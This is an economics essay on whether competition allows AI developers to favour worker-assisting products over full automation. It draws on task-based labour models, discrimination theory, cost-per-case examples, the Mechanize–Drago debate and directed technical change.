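# Whether market competition permits AI developers to deliberately preserve human roles

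## What it means to preserve a human role

An assisted AI product needs a person to take part in the work, as when a program suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides, while an autonomous product completes the work on its own. Some AI developers, the companies that build AI models or the products that run on them, say they will favour assisted products because they want people to keep paid roles in the economy. It is unclear whether they can keep this promise, because their rivals are free to sell full automation and many customers want lower costs.

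A human role is any part of production in which a person earns money by doing something, deciding something or being responsible for it. It need not be a whole job. A radiologist who no longer reads most scans but signs the reports and takes the blame for errors still has a role. A developer exercises restraint when it holds back an autonomous product it could build and sell, or instead builds one that assists workers. Judging whether restraint protects anyone requires an account of what jobs consist of and how machines affect them. Economists have terms for this, but they don't all use them the same way.

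### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation start with the task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lays out the standard model, in which a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever has the lower unit cost. If a worker costs $30 an hour and answers six customer queries in that hour, each answer costs $5. If software can answer queries equally well for $1 each, the firm uses the software.

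In automation, a machine takes over a task that a person did before. Augmentation makes a person more productive at a task they still do. New task creation gives people work that did not exist before. Data science is a standard example. US statistical agencies first recognised it as an occupation in 2018, and by 2024 it employed 246,000 people in the United States.

Workers can lose a task without losing their job, because some tasks are hard to separate from the rest of the job. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that most professionals file their own travel expenses. Nobody hires them for that, but only the traveller knows why the expense arose. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate its tasks, and not just on which tasks AI can perform. Technology can also eliminate a whole job,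 as it did with telephone switchboard operators, who numbered 350,000 in the United States in 1950. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) contrasts that case with running an economics journal, where the internet changed many of the editor's tasks but did not eliminate the job.

The coding rules in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) recognise augmentation only where the technology assists a worker "in a way that still reduces human labor input", which makes augmentation a milder form of labour saving. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague", arguing that in an Amazon warehouse it is unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. This criticism is fair for whole products and workplaces, but weaker for a single step of work, where one can check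 who does the step after the technology is introduced. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production this way, with each step manual, augmented or automated, and the firm then grouping steps into tasks and tasks into jobs. A single product may well automate some steps and augment others.

### Five kinds of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They illustrate the definition with aircraft mechanics, who need specific training and federal certification. The trade employed 161,000 people in the United States in 2024, at a median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy.

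The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct the work so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The airline still needs people to do the work, at least until robots improve, but it has no reason to keep paying for certified expertise, so pay falls even if the airline hires more people.

The AMT Assistant helps mechanics (AMTs, in the trade's abbreviation) who already know the job. The mechanic uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and the tool recommends tests and procedures, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. This lets mechanics take on rarer and harder faults. It also helps novices become skilled faster, which is less welcome to veterans because they are no longer the only ones doing the difficult repairs.

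AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them once they start working. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers don't take jobs from people already doing it.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories and rate each by its effect on the value of expertise and on labour's share of income, with examples mostly from electrical work. Of the three tools, the Automator is an automating technology and Liftoff is one that creates new tasks. The Assistant fits two categories because it creates some new tasks and is also "expertise-leveling", meaning that it lets less expert workers do what once took more expertise. The other two categories are labour-augmenting technologies, which make workers better at their existing tasks, and capital-augmenting technologies, which improve machines already in use.

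| Category | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
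| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics | Up | Up | Yes |

Only the last row gets a clear yes, because expertise pays only when it is scarce and necessary for something people will buy. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Automation removes the need for expertise, and levelling makes it less scarce. A faster cable stripper directly changes neither, but it lets electricians produce more, which may lower the price of their work by more than their output rises. New tasks require expertise that few people have yet.

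Such tasks have mattered a great deal in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 held occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Still, "unambiguously" is a strong word. They report that Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but the vast majority were in warehousing and delivery, where pay was low because the skills were easy to acquire. They consider this closer to more of the same work than to new work. They also report that after 1980 new work appeared disproportionately in professional, technical and managerial occupations, so most of it did not go to the clerks and production workers without degrees whose tasks machines had taken over. New tasks therefore raise the demand for labour as a whole but may not help the workers whose tasks were automated.

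### Expertise that is both widespread and scarce

The economist Joshua Gans found a paradox in the definition. A pro-worker technology must apparently both expand workers' capabilities, which lets more people do more things, and make expertise more valuable, which normally means making it scarcer. Gans draws a comparison with education, which levels expertise. When few people could read, those few did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Nobody concludes from this that schooling is bad for workers, yet under the five categories it would rate no better than "ambiguous".

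Research by one of the three economists largely supports Gans. Autor and Thompson compared two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from about $13 to about $18. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern holds across the 303 occupations in the study. A technology that changes how much expertise a job requires tends to raise either pay or access to the job, so a developer who promises both is unlikely to deliver both.

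But Autor and Thompson also found, in the same data, that occupations that gained tasks grew and their wages rose. A change in expertise acts like a shift in the supply of qualified people, while additional tasks act like a rise in demand. If demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it, more people can acquire the skill and all of them can earn more. So the paradox refutes the one-sentence definition and shows that the verdict on levelling tools depends on whether one sides with incumbents or entrants, but it does not apply to the creation of new tasks. Gans also asks what the market fails to price here, as it fails to price pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues allege several market failures, but those affect whether anyone should intervene, not what "pro-worker" means.

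If a developer wants to preserve human roles, someone has to specify whose. In Gans's formal model of job design, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, protecting the bundle of tasks in a top job can eliminate the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. For example, a law partner might keep every part of the partner's job but get research from a machine instead of a paralegal, whose role would then disappear.

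### More output from each worker, fewer workers

A tool can also augment every worker who uses it and still shrink the workforce, without automating any task. Suppose a firm employs 100 people who each draft ten wills a week, or 1,000 in total. A new tool lets each of them draft 20. The firm cuts its price, and orders rise by 40 percent, to 1,400 a week. The firm now needs only 70 people, who do the same tasks as before but twice as fast, and the other 30 have left. If orders had risen to 2,500, the firm would have needed 125 people.

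Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so it falls whenever demand grows by less than productivity. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops by one percent. If the price falls in step with labour cost per unit, and the elasticity is a constant ε, multiplying productivity by A multiplies employment by A^(ε−1). Employment therefore grows with productivity if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the example of the wills, ε is about 0.49.

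Technology can add jobs in an industry at first and cut them later. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, fitted a simple model of demand to textiles, steel and cars, and it accurately predicted both the rise and the later fall of employment in all three. Demand was highly elastic at first, so manufacturing added jobs for over a century, even in industries where technology was changing fast. Then demand became inelastic, and further technical progress cut jobs. Bessen expects AI's effect on jobs to depend on the elasticity of demand too. The 30 will-drafters may still find other work, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that productivity gains may later raise demand for labour in other activities. But the word "assisted" on a product does not guarantee employment where people use it.

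Partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb show this in *O-Ring Automation* with a model of work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one botched task spoils the whole. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

### From the developer to the final buyer

Developers seldom decide who does what in an office. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the links among about 9,700 organisations. Chip makers supply cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, whose models go to application builders and then to businesses and consumers. Many companies hold several of these positions, so the supply chain is more of a network than a line. In legal work, according to *The Economics of AI Supply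 Chain Regulation* (2026), Harvey and Thomson Reuters adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data and sell the result as legal assistants. A law firm that buys one is the customer firm, and it decides how to divide the work between lawyers and software. The firm's client is the final buyer, and clients' demand for cheaper legal work determines whether the firm ends up like the one with 70 will-drafters or the one with 125.

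Whether a human role is preserved depends heavily on what the customer firm decides. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) stresses that a job's exposure to AI does not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, whether it will give the AI a particular task, or whether a worker will lose a job. Acemoglu and two colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their assignments and checks the results, with Amazon Flex, an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two are similar as technology but that employers want very different things from them. They also admit that they cannot tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. Large business users can also influence the companies that supply their models, as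 *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes.

Developers compete for customers, capital and staff, and to build more capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how these are connected. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it will need more money. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing and attributes largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'.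 Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it gets its AI to help build better AI. Cen and colleagues list technical talent, along with computing power and data, among the inputs that a small number of organisations control. A developer that gives up sales may therefore find it harder to raise money, and with less money it can buy less computing power and hire fewer researchers.

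Whether a developer can deliberately preserve human roles depends on three questions that people often conflate. The first is whether restraint costs the developer money. It may not, if customers will pay as much for a product that assists workers as for an autonomous one. The second is whether the developer can afford any such cost, given what its investors expect and what its rivals are doing. The third is whether its restraint changes the outcome for workers. A rich developer could forgo revenue for years and still save no jobs if the customers it turned away bought autonomous products elsewhere or ran an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use.

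## What restraint costs an AI developer and who can pay for it

When a developer gives up profit to keep people in work, rivals that don't can charge less or spend more on research, and may eventually take its customers. Economists have long argued that competition removes such firms, but the original versions of this argument were more limited than people often suppose.

### How competition selects firms

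Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compares markets to natural selection. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving.

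The same reasoning applies to hiring. Suppose wages rise and every employer reports in a survey that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive, and the average surviving firm uses less labour. A fall in the price of AI could have the same effect among customer firms, even if none of them decided to replace workers, as long as some already relied on AI more than others and were cheaper to run as a result.

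In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that managers may not solve the equations in economics textbooks, but economists could assume they behave as if they did, because businesses that don't maximize profit tend to lose resources. Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm needs positive profits, which may fall well short of the highest possible ones, and only has to outdo its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". So a developer can forgo some profit and survive if it still makes some, at least until a much more profitable rival appears.

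The two versions are equivalent when competition is so intense that only firms that get nearly everything right can cover their costs. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) quotes the economist Stephen Enke making this argument in 1951. Alchian had already called perfect competition "a very implausible assumption".

Later theorists tried to work out how a firm that doesn't maximise profit would disappear. Blume and Easley describe two routes: the firm uses up its retained earnings, or investors stop funding it. The first route removes such firms in a simple model where prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. It is less reliable when prices change as firms grow and shrink, because the firms' profitability ranking also changes, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Dutta and Radner, whose work Blume and Easley summarise, showed that the policy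 with the highest expected profit does not give a firm its best chance of survival. A firm that follows it pays its owners so much that a run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

The second route depends on who the investors are. Investors with mistaken expectations may fund a firm that does not maximise profit, and the firm's survival then depends on theirs. The same should be true of investors who knowingly accept a lower return. This matters a lot for AI developers like Anthropic, which have to keep raising money to pay for computing. Their survival over the next few years depends on whether investors keep funding them, and investors may judge restraint by its expected effect on growth.

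### Employers who pay for a preference

The best-studied case of firms sacrificing profit over whom they employ is discrimination. In Gary Becker's 1957 theory, prejudiced employers forfeit income to avoid hiring members of some group. Becker explains in *Discrimination, Economic* that the amount they are willing to forfeit measures the strength of their prejudice. A developer that wants to protect workers has a very different motive, but its commitment can be measured the same way, by the income it would give up. A developer that sells assisted products only where they are more profitable anyway has not yet shown any commitment.

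Becker's theory implies that prejudice puts an employer at a competitive disadvantage. An employer who refuses to hire women, for instance, must hire equally skilled men at higher pay. In a perfectly competitive market, employers without the prejudice have lower costs and eventually drive the others out of business (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1999).

There is some evidence that this happens. *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) followed Austrian start-ups and compared each one's share of female employees with its industry's average. Firms that began with unusually few women closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a median share, and highly discriminatory firms that survived hired more women over time. In the United States, Devah Pager revisited 170 firms six years after teams of black, white and Latino applicants had applied for jobs there. Pacific Standard's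 *Racist Hiring Practices Hurt Employers Too* reports that 36 percent of the firms that had discriminated against black applicants had failed, compared with 17 percent of the others.

Neither result proves that the preference caused the firms to fail, since badly run businesses may both discriminate and fail. The American figure also rests on few cases. Nearly a quarter of the 170 firms discriminated, and the 36 percent of those that failed amount to only about 15 firms. Even if discrimination explains the whole difference, nearly two-thirds of the discriminating firms were still in business after six years. Becker wrote that competition often reduces the effects of prejudice but had not eliminated them, contrary to what some nineteenth-century enthusiasts for markets had expected.

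### When a costly preference survives

Market power is the most obvious protection. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics account, employers who face little competition for their products can keep discriminating indefinitely. Similarly, a developer whose model is well ahead of its rivals' could refuse to sell an autonomous product and still keep its customers for as long as the lead lasts.

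Alchian and Kessel (1962) argued in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* that if a monopoly could earn more than it does, someone will want to buy it and run it for profit. Competition among investors can therefore impose the discipline that competition for customers does not. Market power protects an AI developer's preference for preserving human roles only if the people who hold that preference also keep control of the company, so the developer's promises depend heavily on its ownership structure.

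Alchian and Kessel had another explanation for why monopolies seemed to indulge their managers' tastes. The state watches their profits. A regulated utility that earns too much has to cut its prices, so it could not have kept the money it spends on plush offices or congenial staff. They thought a large unregulated company such as General Motors might behave the same way if it feared that high profits would provoke the government. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) applies the law of demand to discrimination, saying that people discriminate less when it costs them more. The same should be true of restraint. If a developer expects governments to respond to mass layoffs with taxes or bans, some of the profit it gives up by holding back is profit it would have lost anyway. Public anger about jobs could therefore make restraint cheaper before any law passes.

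Owners can also accept a lower return. Alchian and Kessel call the gap between what such an owner could earn and does earn an "equalizing difference". Market pressure will not remove it, because the owner is getting something else for the money. Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, found that an employer's survival can depend on whether the employer dislikes one group or favours another. In Goldberg's version of Becker's model, employers who favour a group survive in the long run alongside employers with no preference.

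Suppose a business could earn $100,000 a year, but its owner accepts $90,000 because they value employing certain people at more than the $10,000 difference. A buyer who cares only about money would value the business at what $100,000 a year is worth. The owner values it more than that, so they won't sell. An employer who dislikes a group has an incentive to sell, because someone without that dislike would get more out of the same business. A developer that values human work looks more like the owner who favours certain people, which gives some reason to think its restraint could last.

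But this owner has no lenders or outside shareholders and doesn't need the business to grow, so the shop can earn ten percent less for decades. An AI developer that earns ten percent less has less to spend on its next model, and if that model is worse than its rivals', the next year's loss will be bigger than ten percent. Goldberg's result applies to a firm whose sacrifice stays the same size from year to year, but the sacrifice a leading AI developer makes through restraint may grow.

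Customers can pay for the preference instead. *Discrimination, Taste For* points out that the market does not discipline customers who discriminate, because they are willing to bear the cost themselves. If enough people will pay extra to talk to a human adviser, a developer that sells tools to advisers makes no sacrifice. Staff can also bear some of the cost. Employees who dislike working alongside some group want higher wages to do it, and by the same logic, researchers who care about human roles might accept lower pay from a developer that protects those roles. The savings could be worthwhile, since a few researchers in the field command enormous salaries.

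Finally, a developer can choose its market. Alchian and Kessel reasoned that people with a taste for discrimination would move into trades where indulging it cost them nothing. Similarly, a developer that prefers assisted products might move into medicine or law, where a qualified person often has to sign the work. It would lose little by its restraint, but most of the roles it protected would already be safe.

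### The cost of one support case

In an invented example, a support worker earns $22 an hour and settles four cases an hour with an AI assistant. Each case costs the employer $6, made up of $5.50 in labour and $0.50 in software. An autonomous agent costs $1 a case but gets five more cases in every hundred wrong than the worker does. If each error costs the employer E dollars in refunds, repeat calls and lost business, the agent's full cost per case is 1 + 0.05E dollars, which equals the worker's $6 when E is $100.

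| Cost of an error | Assisted worker | Agent with 5 extra errors per 100 | Agent with 2.5 extra errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $6.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| $100 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $3.50 |
| $200 | $6.00 | $11.00 | $6.00 |

Halving the extra error rate doubles the break-even point to $200. At one extra error per hundred, it would be $500. As the agent becomes more accurate, it therefore becomes worth using for work in which mistakes are more expensive.

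For a firm where an error costs $20, the agent's full cost is $2 per case. A developer that wants to keep the worker in place can cut the price of its assistant, but that price is only $0.50. Even with free software, an assisted case costs $5.50, so the developer would have to pay the firm $3.50 per case to match the agent. Labour costs eleven times as much as the software here, so a discount on the software can hardly affect the choice.

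The revenue a developer gives up through restraint depends on its competitors. This customer would pay up to $5 a case for the agent; above that price, the assisted worker is cheaper. A developer with no competitors could charge almost $5, so it would forgo almost $4.50 a case by selling only the $0.50 assistant, and the worker would keep the job. If competitors sell equally good agents for $1, the developer forgoes much less revenue, but the customer buys one of those agents and the worker still loses the job.

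The result depends heavily on the gap between the wage and the price of the agent. In a country where the same labour cost $1 a case, the assisted worker would be cheaper than the agent whenever an error cost more than $10. The example also assumes that the firm bears the full cost of its errors. If callers bear part of the loss, through wasted time or wrong advice, the agent looks cheaper to the firm than it really is. The example leaves out anything the worker contributes besides preventing errors, such as the money brought in by persuading callers not to cancel their subscriptions. The five extra errors are also an assumption, since only experiments can establish how many mistakes people prevent.

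A better assistant would help, but it might not preserve as many jobs as its developer hoped. To match the agent's $2 a case while still paying $0.50 for software, the firm would have to cut its labour cost to $1.50 a case. A worker paid $22 an hour would then have to settle nearly 15 cases an hour instead of four. The role would survive, but the firm would need little more than a quarter of its workers to handle the same number of cases.

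The example also treats all cases as alike. Suppose an error costs $20 in nine cases out of ten and $400 in the tenth, perhaps because the caller is a large client. Using the agent for everything costs an average of $3.90 a case, and using assisted workers for everything costs $6. If the firm can tell the cases apart, it can send the routine ones to the agent and the risky ones to assisted workers, for an average of $2.40. People then keep a tenth of the work without a subsidy. A developer could make money by selling a product that sorts cases well, although it would be selling automation for the other nine-tenths.

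### Whether someone will build it anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go well beyond the selection argument in *The future of AI is already written*. Writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, they argue that developers face a false choice between building agents that replace workers and building tools that assist them. In their view, agents will come regardless, so developers can only speed up their arrival or wait for others to build them.

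Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* disputes the Mechanize essay section by section. Drago compares the essay's outlook to the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, and objects that it excuses people from responsibility for what they build. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. The Mechanize essay ends by asking software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing one of the alternatives that his reply recommends.

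The essay conflates the claim that someone will build systems that can do whole jobs with the claim that no one can profitably build systems that assist workers instead. If only the first claim is true, a developer can still profit from products that assist workers, even while its rivals sell full automation.

Most of the historical evidence in the essay supports the first claim. Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

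Drago replies with technologies that people could have used and didn't. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts, and the Romans made a concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two millennia. These are good counterexamples to the essay's strongest claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They are weaker evidence against its forecast about AI. Alchian distinguished the chance that anyone tries a way of doing business from the chance that it survives once tried. In Mesoamerica no one seems to have tried carts, so no trader had to compete with a rival who used them. Several companies are already trying to automate whole jobs, and one developer's refusal will not stop the others.

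Barnett and colleagues say that countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity were nearly as good, but could not give up nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning, which governments have also restrained, looks like an exception. They respond that it became feasible only about a generation ago and that its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear.

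Drago's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is strongest here. If a technology spreads, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, either the advantage was too small or not enough time has passed. No outcome could count against such a theory. But the essay also contains a narrower prediction, that people will not forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic gains. This prediction is quite plausible for AI, and one can test it by measuring the gains before seeing whether the technology spreads. Drago shows that the evidence for a general law of history is poor, but that does not refute the narrower prediction.

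The nuclear example counts against the second claim. After people built nuclear power stations, companies still made money from coal, gas and dams. Alternatives to a powerful technology can stay profitable, depending on cost and what buyers want.

The essay concedes that delay may be possible, which matters to people who are partway through their careers. Barnett and colleagues oppose delay because they think full automation would bring great benefits, including material abundance and much longer lives. Drago responds by citing Barnett's own earlier estimate of about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. Mechanize expects governments to redistribute the wealth, but Drago doubts that people with no economic power could insist on it. This dispute bears on whether a developer should want to pay for restraint,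 but it can't settle whether competition will allow a developer to do so.

### Whether the alternative can pay

Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on an example about cleaning rooms to argue that products that assist workers will lose to products that replace them. A human cleaner with a better vacuum or a robotic arm always has to be in the room, while a manufacturer can produce a thousand humanoid robots to clean a thousand rooms at once on their own. They say this logic applies to virtually every job.

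The example shows that autonomous products can expand without hiring anyone, which is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that they cost less, because it includes no prices or mistakes. Cleaning is also a favourable case, since a badly cleaned room is usually cheap to put right. In the support example, the agent is clearly cheaper when an error costs $20 but more expensive when one costs $200. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the agents' error rates will keep falling until people have nothing left to add. They may be right, but that forecast depends on the relative abilities of people and machines, not on how many robots a factory can make.

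Drago's first answer is that few people can advance the most capable AI, so money does not reliably buy progress, and those few can choose what to build. Drago mentions a researcher who turned down a billion dollars from Meta and reportedly accepted only after the company added another $500 million. The initial refusal supports Drago's argument, but the acceptance suggests that enough money can still recruit such people. A restrained developer has an advantage if enough of these researchers prefer to work there, but rivals can use the profits of automation to bid for them. AI also does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, which is likely to make progress depend less on individual researchers.

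Drago also argues that Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit if its goal were inevitable. This argument is weak because a company can be certain that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner, or want to be the one that profits from it.

Drago's more interesting proposal is a "countermarket." A technology that harms people creates demand for protection from it, and workers who face replacement will want tools that keep them competitive. Drago suggests, for example, that individuals could own AI models that learn from their private knowledge, and could put those models to work for themselves.

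Desperate workers would surely want such tools, but they are not always good customers. Suppose the support worker went freelance and bought the $0.50 assistant herself. Where an error costs $20, she would have to accept $1.50 a case to match the agent's $2, which is $6 an hour at her present speed. The assistant would be worth buying only if it left her better off than another job would, and it would not. Most workers are also employees, and their employers decide whether to keep them, whatever tools they own. The countermarket looks most promising for self-employed people whose knowledge of their clients or their trade is hard to copy.

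Drago also expects assisted products to improve faster, because their developers would get more feedback. More individuals want help than enterprises want automation, and individuals adopt new products faster. Solar panels became cheap in much the same way as production grew. Drago admits in a note that many small customers may bring in less money than a few large ones, and adds that the market will become much less attractive if ordinary consumers lose their purchasing power. For that reason, Drago urges developers to start now.

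When Drago wrote in late 2025, both sides agreed that assisted products were more useful than agents for the time being. Even the aggressive forecasters Drago cited expected no more than "stumbling agents" that year. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the head start Drago was counting on has already shrunk in some kinds of work.

Drago concedes at the end of the case for assisted products that neither side can guarantee its approach will work. The reply's main precedent is renewable energy, which took decades to become competitive with fossil fuels and needed subsidies to last that long. A developer whose assisted products are not yet competitive would need similar funding, and customers who can buy a cheaper agent have little reason to provide it.

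## How profit steers the direction of invention

Developers choose what to research largely based on what they expect to sell. If autonomous products promise more profit, few developers will spend heavily on products that assist people, which may then fall further behind. The theory of directed technical change, which began as a remark about wages, explains how prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of technology people invent.

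### From Hicks to Acemoglu

In 1932 the economist John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of factors of production such as labour and machinery encourages invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". If wages rise, for example, people look for ways to save labour.

Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, describes how economists tried to turn this into a theory. In the 1960s Charles Kennedy and others assumed that the faster a firm improves the productivity of its workers, the slower it can improve that of its machines, and that it picks the combination that cuts its current costs fastest. Nobody could explain why a firm would do that instead of maximising profit over time. But models in which firms maximised long-run profit didn't work either. Once a firm could choose its technology as well as its workers and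 machines, doubling everything more than doubled output, so the firm had no best plan.

Acemoglu and Michael Kiley solved this in the late 1990s by separating inventors from the firms that use inventions. In this model, inventors hold patents, so they can charge more than their costs, and they sell to producers who compete with one another. Inventors work on whatever kind of machine will earn them the most. The AI industry has a similar structure, since developers do much of the research and customer firms choose what to buy.

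### The price effect and the market-size effect

Suppose an economy has two inputs, labour (L) and computing (C), and an inventor can develop tools for either. Acemoglu first applied the model to skilled and unskilled workers, but the algebra is the same. In lecture notes for an MIT course, Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, derives the profit from each kind of tool. Dividing the profit on a computing tool by the profit on a labour tool gives:

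profit ratio = (p_C / p_L)^(1/β) × (C / L)

Here p_C and p_L are the prices of the goods that computing and labour produce, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly demand for tools responds to those prices. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, calls the first part the price effect. A tool is worth more if it helps make expensive goods, which favours tools for scarce inputs. The second part is the market-size effect. A tool is also worth more if more of the input that uses it is available, which favours tools for plentiful inputs.

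If computing becomes more plentiful, its tools gain users, but the goods it produces become cheaper. How much cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, σ, which measures how readily one replaces the other when their relative price changes. If computing is a good substitute for labour, firms can absorb a lot more of it without much of a fall in price. With existing technology held fixed, the profit ratio is then proportional to (C / L)^(1 − 1/σ). Doubling the amount of computing relative to labour has these effects:

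| σ | Market-size effect | Price effect | Profit from computing tools relative to labour tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

When σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger than the price effect, and inventors turn to computing. When σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger, and they develop more tools for workers.

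Inventions that make workers more productive may reduce demand for them. Suppose a delivery firm has ten vans, each with a driver, and someone invents a system that lets one driver control two vans. The firm now needs only five drivers unless it buys more vans. If vans had become cheaper instead, the firm would have bought more of them and hired more drivers. When two inputs are poor substitutes, improving one of them reduces the relative demand for it. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider this the more realistic case for capital and labour. They therefore conclude that someone who wants higher wages should favour innovations that improve machines over ones that improve workers.

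Acemoglu proves that, in his model, invention always shifts relative demand toward the input that has become more plentiful. If σ is above 1, inventors improve that input and firms want more of it. If σ is below 1, inventors improve the other input and firms then need less of it. If σ is above 2, the shift is strong enough to raise the relative price of the plentiful input. Companies can add computing much faster than the population can grow, so in this model invention should keep shifting relative demand away from labour. Wages could still rise if total output grew fast enough.

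Market size also depends on who pays. In a model by Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, inventors design for rich countries with many skilled workers, because poor countries copy the results without paying. The resulting technology is poorly suited to workers in poor countries. AI developers likewise have the most reason to design for customers with large wage bills, so workers elsewhere may be affected by products that don't suit their labour market.

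### Automating old tasks or creating new ones

In the model described so far, inventors only improve existing inputs. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built another, in which inventors choose between automating existing tasks and creating new ones for people. Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, while new tasks add to the work people do. If firms automate ten tasks and create ten comparable ones, people have as much to do as before, though they have to learn different work.

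In the model in *The Race between man and machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), automation raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what the economy produces. This makes creating new tasks for people more profitable and reduces the saving from automating existing ones, which tends to keep automation and the creation of new tasks in balance.

Suppose it costs $20 to have a person do a task and $18 to have a machine do it. A firm saves $2 by automating. If automation elsewhere lowers the cost of the person to $17, the firm keeps the person. It may also launch a new service that takes the same amount of labour and sells for $19, which would have lost money before. This can happen even if wages don't fall, as long as they grow more slowly than productivity. Employers then find new uses for people because labour has become cheaper relative to what it produces,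 though some people whose old work disappeared may still be worse off.

The balance fails if machines are cheap enough. If the machine costs $3, firms would keep automating until the person's cost fell below $3. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, find that firms automate every task if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to the wage. Korinek warns in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* that if machines can do more and more jobs cheaply, their cost will set the market wage, which could eventually fall below what people need to live on.

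Balance can also fail because new tasks come too slowly. Cheap labour gives inventors a reason to look for new tasks, but Acemoglu and Restrepo say this incentive may not be strong enough.

The assumption I would expect AI to strain most is that people start out better than machines at new tasks.

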